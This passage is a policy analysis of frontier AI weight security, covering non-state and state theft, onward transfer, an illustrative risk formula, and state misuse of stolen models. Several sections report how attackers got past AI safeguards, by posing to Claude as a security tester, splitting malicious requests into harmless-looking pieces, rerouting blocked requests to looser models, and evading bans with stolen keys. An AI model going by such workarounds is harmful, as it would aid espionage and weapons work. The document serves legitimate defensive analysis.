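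But a seller's reluctance to work for terrorists is a weak defence, because the seller may never learn who the client is. An order to steal a company's AI model looks like ordinary industrial espionage, and a terrorist group could place it through a front company or an investigator. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the trade in hacking tools and their opacity as a gap in current policy.

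### AI as a cheaper substitute

A group that cannot find or trust a good hacker can now try an AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It compares a Russian espionage group, affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, and a single French-speaking hacktivist. All of them attacked many victims in campaigns that would previously have needed teams of skilled people. The hacktivist targeted 42 organizations connected to European politics and got inside at least 14. One ShinyHunters affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, operators linked to ShinyHunters copied more than a terabyte from a technology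 company.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic first described cyberattacks in which AI agents do most of the work and people pick the targets. Anthropic traces this approach to a state, but by September 2026 it had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download free software that does much of the same job.

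A ready supply of zero-days is one of the main things that separate OC4 attackers from OC3 ones on RAND's scale, so the most relevant case is a group in Changsha, China, that used Claude to look for them. The group, which included two undergraduates, had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one automated search turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may have been false alarms, but the group also confirmed, in its own lab, several new flaws in a major security product. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, so the group may have had a state client, but its method did not require one. The NCSC had forecast that AI would highly likely help skilled attackers find zero-days if they could adapt models or build their own, whereas this group used a commercial model.

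At least one criminal has used these methods to target a frontier model. A Russian-speaking extortionist, who had previously robbed hotel booking companies, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed. The extortionist seems to have wanted to use the model, and Anthropic does not mention any attempt to steal the weights.

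These cases support only limited conclusions, because Anthropic picked its most notable ones and mainly sees what attackers do with its own models. None of the attacks depended on a technique new to defenders, and people still chose the targets and decided what to do with what they stole. Most of the victims were also much easier targets than a company at SL3. The cases show that one person with AI can do a large amount of competent work, but not that such a person can get through layers of defence designed to stop experts.

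In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

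That is a rapid change, but the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks will succeed. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, devised the score themselves and chose accounts with enough detail to classify. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. This figure is more informative about weight theft, because a thief must make such moves to get from an employee's laptop to the weights. That share may have grown since. In one of the ShinyHunters cases from the September report, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

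AI has some practical advantages over a hired hacker. It costs less, works regardless of who the client is, and cannot be called to testify against them. The developer can detect and ban an attacker's account, but the hacktivist got around this for a month by using access keys stolen from other customers, and nobody monitors an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine. AI also helps defenders. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that do not. A leading AI developer should keep pace, though some of its suppliers may not.

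### Attempts to restrain the market

Governments have mostly tried to restrain spyware, because other governments have used it against journalists and dissidents. About forty countries coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has covered intrusion software since 2013. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. NSO survived, and the Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that somebody had used its Pegasus spyware that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement.

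The sanctions on Operation Zero freeze any property the broker has in the United States and generally forbid Americans to deal with it. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that they were the first under a US law against the theft of trade secrets. A Russian broker with Russian and Asian customers can probably keep operating despite them. According to the State Department, Operation Zero's owner had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. Williams's 87-month prison sentence may do more good by deterring other employees from selling what they have access to.

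The broadest effort is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. Twenty-seven countries have signed its code for governments, which it calls "voluntary and non-binding". On 11 November 2026 it added guidelines under which companies should vet customers, build in safeguards and stop sales where serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 43 countries attended the conference and 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines. Companies that ignore the guidelines face no penalties. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), a researcher at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says there is no clear way to track what countries are doing to carry out their commitments.

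So far the market has kept growing. The NCSC counted more than 80 countries that had bought commercial intrusion software in 2023 and about 100 in April 2026, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). These customers are governments, so the figure is weak evidence about terrorists and criminals, but each new customer is another place from which a tool can leak. Access brokers and ransomware gangs already break the law and have no reason to follow a voluntary code.

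### The level of security this calls for

Hired hackers, bought tools and AI all improve a group's technical skill. None of them provides planted employees, wiretaps or protection from prosecution, so a rich criminal gang with the best model it can get still falls well short of a leading intelligence service. Such a gang belongs somewhere between OC3 and OC4. This weakens the common view that SL3 is enough against non-state thieves, but it does not justify requiring SL5 to stop them.

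SL3 already accounts for zero-days, so a gang that buys one or two should not get past it. A gang with a steady supply might, because it could attack each layer of defence through a different flaw. A developer worried about non-state theft should therefore meet SL3 in full and add the parts of SL4 that still work when any piece of software may be compromised, most importantly isolating the machines that hold the weights. It needs SL4's protections against planted agents and physical attack less, unless an extremist group already has a follower on the developer's staff.

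This judgement rests on indirect evidence, since nobody appears to have published a test of hired hackers or AI agents against a system known to meet SL3. Developers could run such a test by giving a small outside team a few million dollars, several months and the best available models. They would need to repeat it as models improve.

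## Could weights stolen by a state end up with terrorists or criminals?

SL3 is not meant to stop a foreign intelligence service, so a developer at that level has to consider that a state might steal the weights. Terrorists and criminals could then get them from that state through onward transfer, which is the passing of stolen weights from the first thief to anyone else. A government might transfer the weights deliberately, by giving them to a group that fights on its behalf or by publishing them. It might also lose control of them if an official sells a copy, another thief steals one, or somebody leaks one by mistake.

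### Would a government hand the weights over?

Governments often arm groups that fight on their side. Libya shipped guns and Semtex explosive to the Provisional IRA in the 1980s, and Iran has supplied Hezbollah with missiles for decades. But there is no confirmed case of a government giving a terrorist group a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon for a mass-casualty attack, even though several sponsors of terrorism have had chemical weapons.

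The political scientists Lieber and Press attribute this restraint, in the nuclear case, to fear of retaliation. Over a decade, investigators identified the group behind 97 percent of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press argue that the group's sponsor would then be easy to identify, since few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one or two sponsors. The Belfer Center's policy brief of their study, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, concludes that giving terrorists a bomb would be as suicidal as launching one. A critical reply from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation still accepts that deliberate transfer is highly unlikely. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) is more cautious, calling it uncertain whether suppliers can be deterred by tracing their material.

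This deterrent would be weaker for weights. Nuclear material has physical properties that can help investigators work out where it came from, but a model that helped someone make a pathogen would leave no trace in the pathogen. If the police seized the group's servers and recognized the model, they would know which developer had trained it, but not who had stolen it or how many thieves had held it since.

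However, a government also has less reason to give the group weights than to give it a missile, because it can run the model on its own servers and give the group an account. It can then watch what the group does, cut off its access, and keep the theft secret. Misuse by the group would be just as bad for the victims, even though the group never had the weights.

Levi, who studied how to deter states from helping nuclear terrorists, distinguishes transfers that a government authorizes from breaches of its security. Threats work better against authorized transfers, because a government chooses to make them, than against breaches such as theft by a corrupt contractor.

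### Sale by an official or contractor

Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to the Russian broker Operation Zero, had a background that is supposed to make someone trustworthy. Uren (2025) reports that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the companies that became Trenchant, an exploit-making unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. He rose to become Trenchant's general manager. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole the eight components over three years, which cost his employer $35 million. He signed written contracts with the broker that promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and included regular payments for technical support.

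Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that the executive, according to his lawyer, sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm". Whatever he intended, he could not control what the broker did with them.

A state that stole weights would have employees and contractors with the same temptations, as the charges against Chengdu 404's hackers suggest. A Chinese or Russian official caught selling the weights could expect a much harsher sentence than Williams got. But the seller would also earn more, since the same weights can be sold to any number of buyers.

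A. Q. Khan's nuclear network is the closest historical match, because it began with stolen designs. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He copied centrifuge designs and suppliers' names, and in 1975 he took them back to Pakistan, where he ran the programme that produced the country's bomb-grade uranium. From the late 1980s his network of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a warhead design of Chinese origin. The trade lasted until October 2003, when American and allied authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's permission, which many outside experts doubt. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

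So stolen designs went from one state to at least three others over about fifteen years, and Khan's punishment was house arrest. But all the known customers were governments. A terrorist group would need a server or two to use stolen weights, whereas one with a centrifuge design would still have needed thousands of precisely made machines, a supply of uranium and a place to hide the plant.

### Second thefts and leaks

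Intelligence services steal from each other, and a service that has stolen something valuable becomes a target itself. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian espionage group, had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers and used them for its own spying.

The best-known loss of this kind is EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing system. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept it to itself for five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacked the NSA's hacking unit. Security Affairs reports that the group tried various ways of selling the unit's tools before leaking them. The group published the batch containing EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix for current versions of Windows a month earlier,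 but many organizations had not installed it.

WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, appeared on 12 May. It disrupted hospitals in the UK's National Health Service and caused about $4 billion in losses. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It demanded a ransom but permanently destroyed data, and it spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck lost $870 million and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million, and the White House assessed the total damage at $10 billion. Both attacks came within eleven weeks of the leak, and together they did about $14 billion of damage.

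The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, so other states did the most harm with the leaked exploit. Criminals used it too. Later in 2017 it appeared in Retefe, malware that steals from bank customers (iVerify, 2026). Retaliation was mild by nuclear standards. American prosecutors did not charge Russian officers over NotPetya until October 2020, and the accused were in Russia (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*).

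The NSA may have lost some hacking tools more than once. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that a group called Buckeye was using DoublePulsar in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published it alongside EternalBlue. Schneier, in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, thinks nobody knows whether China and Russia each stole the tools from the NSA or one stole them from the other. The tools were still in use in 2018, after Buckeye seemed to have disbanded, and researchers cited by Threatpost could not tell whether Buckeye had passed them on.

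### What is known about Coruna

The iPhone exploit kit Coruna looks like a complete case of transfer from a state to criminals. It went from a surveillance company's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to Chinese criminals. The evidence for the last two steps is good, because Google Threat Intelligence Group found the same code and exploits on Ukrainian websites that the spies had hacked and on the criminals' fake financial sites. The criminals had added their own program for emptying cryptocurrency wallets, with log messages in Chinese. An iVerify executive told reporters that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*.

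But matching code does not show how the criminals got the kit. The Russian group could have sold it to them, they could have copied it from the Ukrainian sites, or both groups could have bought it from the same broker.

The kit's origin is less certain still. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* says that a state almost certainly built it, very likely the United States, and that somebody leaked or stole it and resold it. Its reasons include the code's quality and comments that read like American programmers' jokes. Two of the exploits also use flaws used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Russia blames on the United States. That overlap is weak evidence, because the Russian security firm Kaspersky had exposed the campaign in 2023 and others could have studied the flaws afterwards. CyberScoop mentions Williams's sentencing a week earlier, but neither Google nor iVerify reported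 a link between him and the kit. Coruna is good evidence that spies' tools reach criminals, but weaker evidence that this particular kit came from a government.

### How fast leaked weights spread

After LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked, both spread too fast for anyone to stop them. On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to its weights on the forum 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, with little effect. A week after the leak, a programmer released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

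On 28 January 2024, the Mistral model appeared under an invented name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. Three days later the company's chief executive said the copy was compressed and carried a watermark, and he did not demand that the copy be removed. A watermark can help a company find out which customer leaked a model, but the company can't use it to recover the copies.

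Both models were harmless by today's standards, and people shared them openly because they wanted others to have them. A gang that paid for stolen weights would have reason to keep them to itself. Weights that a state leaked through carelessness could still spread as LLaMA's did, for example if an engineer copied them to a badly configured cloud account and a stranger found them.

### Publication

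A government might publish stolen weights to hurt the company or country it took them from. According to Schneier, most people believe the Shadow Brokers, who published NSA hacking tools, were a front for the Russian government. If so, Russia chose to embarrass the NSA rather than use the tools in secret, and accepted that criminals would use them too. Publishing a rival's best model would likewise hurt the developer, which would lose much of its income and lead.

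A company could also build on stolen weights and publish the result as its own work. It might not know that the weights its government supplied were stolen. This is a particular concern in China, which has embraced open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes.

The main deterrent to a state publishing stolen weights is exposure, because anyone can examine a published model. In 2024, users found within days that a model released by students at Stanford closely copied one from a Chinese team, and the students withdrew it. More training can make the resemblance harder to detect, though probably not reliably enough for a government that wants to deny the theft. Publication also gives the model to the government's own enemies, including terrorists. A state that stole weights to gain an advantage would lose that advantage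 by publishing them, so publication is more likely once the state has a better model or if it mainly wants to do damage.

### How far weights behave like exploits

The precedents mostly concern hacking tools, and weights differ from them in ways that cut in both directions.

Weights are much larger than exploits, so a developer can watch for terabytes leaving its network. Their size offers less protection after the first theft. A corrupt official can carry them out of a government building on a pocket-sized drive or send them over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, which would take a little over six hours for a model the size of Kimi K3.

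The need for hardware is a better barrier, though a low one. An exploit needs only a laptop, while running a frontier model would cost more than many small extremist cells could afford, though a ransomware gang could pay for it.

Weights are also harder than exploits to capture when they are used. An attacker has to send an exploit to the victim's machine, where others can capture it. Symantec, the security company that discovered Buckeye's early use of DoublePulsar, suspected that the group had rebuilt the tool after watching an NSA attack. Someone who receives a model's output cannot recover the weights from it. A state could keep stolen weights in one well-guarded data centre and let its agencies send requests, as developers let their customers do. If it instead gave copies to several agencies and contractors, thieves would have more places to steal the weights from.

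The difference that most favours thieves is that stolen weights stay useful for longer than exploits such as EternalBlue and Coruna. Once Microsoft and Apple fixed the flaws, those exploits worked only against machines that nobody had updated, but no update can disable stolen weights. A copy that a state passes on or loses three years after the theft will still do everything it did on the first day, although better defences may by then have made some of that less dangerous. The weights could reach others at any point over those years, so even a small yearly risk adds up.

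### The formula

A simple formula combines the two ways in which non-state actors could get the weights. Let *d* be the chance that they steal them directly, *s* the chance that a state steals them, and *t* the chance that, after a state theft, the weights reach non-state actors while still dangerous. The chance of getting them through a state is then *s* × *t*. Non-state actors end up with nothing only if both routes fail, so the chance that they get the weights is

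P = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s* × *t*)

All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of onward transfer is 1 percent by deliberate supply, 4 percent by sale, 4 percent by a second theft, 3 percent by accident and 3 percent by publication. If these are independent, the overall chance of transfer, *t*, is 1 − (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97), or about 14 percent. Several routes that are each unlikely can together make transfer fairly likely.

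Now suppose that under SL3 the chance of direct theft is 5 percent and the chance of theft by a determined state is 60 percent, while state-level security (SL4 or SL5) cuts these to 1 and 10 percent.

| Onward transfer (*t*) | P with SL3 (*d* = 5%, *s* = 60%) | P with state-level security (*d* = 1%, *s* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| 14% | 13.0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 6.0% |

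The common view that SL3 is enough for the misuse goal amounts to reading only the top row. To find where it breaks down, a developer has to choose the highest risk it will accept, P*. Rearranging the formula gives the largest tolerable *t*:

*t* = (P* − *d*) / (*s* × (1 − *d*))

With a ceiling of 10 percent, SL3 is enough only while *t* stays below 0.05 / 0.57, or about 9 percent. Above that, the developer could try to compensate by making direct theft harder, but even if *d* fell to zero, the risk would exceed the ceiling once *t* passed 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17 percent. Beyond that point, only security that stops states from stealing the weights can meet the misuse goal. For a developer that would accept only a 6 percent risk, SL3 stops being enough at a *t* of less than 2 percent.

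The formula assumes that direct theft and transfer through a state are independent. That is doubtful, since one badly protected server could let in both a gang and a spy, but the error is small here. With SL3 and a *t* of 14 percent, the direct risk is 5 percent and the risk through a state is 8.4 percent. P must therefore lie between 8.4 percent, if direct theft happens only alongside transfer through a state, and 13.4 percent, if the two never coincide. The number of states matters more. If two states each had a 60 percent chance of stealing the weights and a 5 percent chance of then losing them, P with SL3 would be 10.6 percent, which is over the ceiling. With one such state, it would be 7.9 percent.

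Nobody has measured *t*, and it can't be calculated from the precedents because they are all cases where secrets got out, and there is no count of the stolen secrets that governments have kept. The record of mass-casualty weapons suggests that a state is very unlikely to give weights to terrorists deliberately. Sales and leaks seem more likely, since the NSA and Trenchant both had strong reasons to guard their tools and failed. For a model that stays dangerous for several years, a total between a few percent and a few tens of percent seems plausible, and the thresholds above fall inside that range. A developer whose model could help a small group kill thousands of people would need good evidence that *t* is near the bottom of the range before treating theft by a state as a problem only for the race between countries.

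## What could a rival state do with stolen weights as a weapon?

A government that steals a model's weights can do serious harm with them even if no terrorist gets a copy and its own AI companies stay years behind. A state that already makes missiles or nerve agents gains little from coaching that could help a small group. It gains more if the model can make up for a shortage of analysts, translators and programmers, or discover something the state's own scientists have not.

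Much of the public evidence on how states misuse AI comes from cases Anthropic selected. The company favours keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, and these cases support its argument. But apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved its strongest models, the ones a thief would most want.

### Cyber operations

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group posed to Claude as a security firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

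A Russian group automated more of its work in 2026. Anthropic thinks it is probably Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the full software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Defenders usually gain some time when they learn to recognize an attacker's malware. This group had AI agents test its tools against security products and rewrite them until the products no longer detected them.

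Both groups could already hack, so AI mainly let them work faster and reach more targets. Those gains could still matter a great deal for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had got into US energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Preparing such attacks takes a lot of work because every network is different, and AI agents can now do much of it.

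### The NSA's warning about encryption

A weakness in a common form of encryption would be more useful to a spy than any single break-in, since it could expose many targets at once. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners of America's most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the agency's text, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), frontier AI companies had told the government of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA calls these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can.

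The NSA did not describe the discoveries or say in its guidance that anyone has broken an algorithm. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). However, Tsai quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal".

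Nothing in the warning suggests that a rival state has made the same discoveries. But while the companies reported theirs, an intelligence service with a stolen model of similar ability could look for such weaknesses and keep them secret. If it succeeded, it could read encrypted messages it had been storing for years. New encryption would not protect those messages, because the service would already have copies encrypted with the old method.

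### Intelligence and conventional weapons

Intelligence services have long had more data than they could read. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of analysts' time protects people from these services more than secrecy does. In one test, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person and sort the people by their interest to an investigator. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, which is not available to the general public, finished in about 11 minutes.

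In other tests, models had to locate people from photographs or posts, and to write guidance software for simulated drones. The table compares the best Claude model on each task with Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model.

| Task | Measure | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a photograph on the map | Median error | 37 km | 385 km |
| Finding a person's home from a week of posts | Median error | 20 km | 26 km |
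| Steering a drone into a vehicle, all settings | Hits | 20% | 1.6% |
| Dropping a load on a slowly moving target | Flights within 5 m | 77% | 53% |

Kimi K3 was close to the best at locating people from their posts. The gap on photographs is smaller than it looks from the median, since Kimi K3 placed 17 percent of them within a kilometre and the best Claude model placed 24 percent. It was much weaker at steering drones. It could fly a route in wind, but when the test jammed or falsified the satellite signal, the drone ended up more than 100 metres from its destination. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle.

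These were simulations, and software that works in a simulation can fail on a real drone. But each model worked without the internet or an engineer to correct its mistakes, so Anthropic treats the scores as a minimum. A state's weapons laboratory would have both internet access and engineers.

People linked to governments are already trying such work. An Iran-linked user used Claude to help compile handbooks for tracking and targeting US warships, drawing on public photographs, transponder data and satellite images. Anthropic also describes six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One user in China, apparently linked to a military academy, built software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through, the user changed the software's standard scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

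Not all six worked for a state. A Russian team building a swarm of attack drones seems to have been freelance, and its claims of government funding are unconfirmed. The cell in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, but Anthropic does not say for whom. It test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In the four weapons-design cases, the users already had relevant expertise and hardware, and mainly used Claude in place of software engineers.

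### Biological and chemical weapons

A state with an old biological or chemical weapons programme might want a model's help designing something new, such as an agent that existing treatments do not work against. A model's ability to help with this is harder to test than its ability to help with a known weapon, because testers have no known answer to compare with the model's.

Anthropic gives five examples of research with both peaceful and military uses. In one, scientists sought a grant to study changes that could help a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade immunity. Their application suggested they were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. They reached Claude through a platform that hid its users' location. Claude's filters blocked the application, and the platform's developer later arranged to send such requests to models with looser rules. In another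 case, a researcher planning work on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models.

In two other cases, the filters let most of the work through, although it involved redesigning toxins for state-supported programmes. Anthropic had built the filters to keep known weapons from novices, and new toxins can also lead to new medicines. Stolen weights would therefore help most with work on dangerous viruses, which the filters were hindering.

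This does not prove that a government is using AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and it does not name their countries. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But well-meaning scientists can work for a weapons programme without knowing it. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

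### Surveillance and repression

The evidence is strongest for surveillance, because state agencies and their contractors already use AI for it in their daily work. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It could produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant removed the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't stop the finished system, which uses a model running on the government's own machines.

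In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write messages in Syrian dialect while trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters. In Iran, one organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts.

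A government needs no technical breakthrough for this kind of work and can do much of it with a model that is far from the best. A stolen frontier model might make fewer mistakes or follow more languages, but the Malian system was possible without one. Weight security is therefore less effective against surveillance than against uses that depend on a model's newest abilities.

### What theft adds

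States can already buy or cheat their way into commercial services, and they can download open-weight models.

| | Commercial service | Open-weight model | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes, though users get around some | Easy to remove | Probably easy to remove |
| Who can see the requests | The developer | Only the state, on its own machines | Only the state, on its own machines |
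| Cut-off | The developer can close accounts | None | None |
| Ability | The best models on sale | Some months behind | The best models, including unreleased ones |

A rival state now has to choose between a more capable model that the developer can monitor and a weaker one that it can run privately. Stolen weights would let it run the more capable model privately. The Chinese user who planned attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a second model on an internal network. Anthropic does not explain how the user divided the work between them, but a military would have good reason to keep its most sensitive data on its own machines.

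Even a domestic service may not be private. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, had been secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude. The requests included surveillance work by someone probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who presumably thought the work had stayed in China. A military running a stolen model on its own servers could give it secret target lists and intercepted messages without that risk, and could also train it further on them.

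States can get around some refusals and bans. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, who had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. The operator of the biologists' platform returned within days of being banned. But a government that relies on a rival country's company risks losing access in a crisis, when it would need it most.

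The loss of monitoring may hurt defenders more. Anthropic learned about the targeting of warships and the Taiwan scenario because the users typed them into its service. It then passed its findings on the warships to government authorities. If the same people had used stolen weights, perhaps nobody outside their own government would have known.

The only advantage of stolen weights over an open-weight model, however, is greater ability. Judging by the tests, that would help a lot with drone guidance but little with finding someone's home from their posts. For a task that no open-weight model can yet do, such as finding a new flaw in encryption, stolen weights could make the task possible.

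### Great powers and smaller states

China can build strong models itself, so a theft would give its military at most a temporary improvement on what it could already use. Anthropic's chief executive has warned of a model "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army". Securing American weights would not prevent that. A great power already has many engineers and analysts, and a model would help it mainly by doing the work of thousands more at once.

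A smaller state may gain more from each copy because it has fewer skilled people. North Korea is one such state, and it has a record of ambitious theft. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. It has also placed many of its IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Running a hundred copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 1,600 chips, costing $48 million to $80 million. North Korea could pay for the chips with a small part of the Bybit money, but export controls would force it to smuggle them.

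Iran has fewer resources than China but has been willing to carry out openly destructive attacks. In 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran and North Korea are already under heavy sanctions, so the threat of more is unlikely to restrain them much. Even with a model, neither could easily make a weapon for which it lacked the materials or factories, a limit that Anthropic also stresses.

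An attack by a smaller state is more likely to be OC4 than OC5, so a developer that reached SL4 but not SL5 could still keep its model from some of the governments most likely to use it recklessly.

### Deterrence

Fear of retaliation does more than lack of skill to stop states from using weapons of mass destruction. It is largely why none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has used one in war since 1945. A stolen model would not remove that fear. If it helped a government create a more dangerous virus, releasing the virus could still bring a devastating response, and the disease could spread to the government's own people. A terrorist group with no territory to lose has less reason to hold back. One copy of the model in the hands of such a group may therefore pose a greater risk of mass killing than many copies in a state's data centre.

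That argument works only if victims can identify the attacker and are willing to respond forcefully. Cyber operations often meet neither condition. NotPetya, for example, drew only a mild response. AI could make attackers even harder to identify. Anthropic has found that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who carried it out, now that lone hackers can use AI.

States have also used chemical weapons on a small scale when they thought they could deny it or withstand the consequences. In 2017, attackers killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. The United States blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions. The following year, Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury that led to the death of a woman with no connection to the target. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100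 Russian diplomats. Both responses were far milder than the retaliation a nuclear attack would provoke.

Threats of retaliation do even less to prevent accidents. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Nobody had decided to release the spores, so fear of retaliation could not have stopped the leak. A model that helped a state run more experiments on dangerous pathogens would create more opportunities for a leak, even if the state never meant to use the pathogens.

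Foreign governments rarely threaten force over surveillance of a state's own citizens, and deterrence has already failed where a war is under way, as in Ukraine. States are already using AI for both domestic surveillance and war, so a developer cannot count on deterrence to make up for weak security.

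## Would stopping weight theft preserve a lead over a rival state?

Even perfect weight security would preserve only the part of a lead that a rival would otherwise have closed by stealing the weights. Rivals also catch up by training on a leader's outputs, copying its methods, hiring its staff and doing good research of their own. The value of weight security therefore depends on how far behind the rival is and how much of that gap it could close without theft.

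### How large the lead is

Researchers measure a lead in months by giving many models the same tests and working out how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Its statistical method, borrowed from exam design, estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The method then finds the ability score that best predicts each model's results, so a high mark on an easy test adds little.

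Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026.

Such figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so K2.6's lag was more than eight months measured against GPT-5 and five months measured against Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI also puts the gap between open and closed models at 8 points. It found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate closing that gap would take about seven months, not four.

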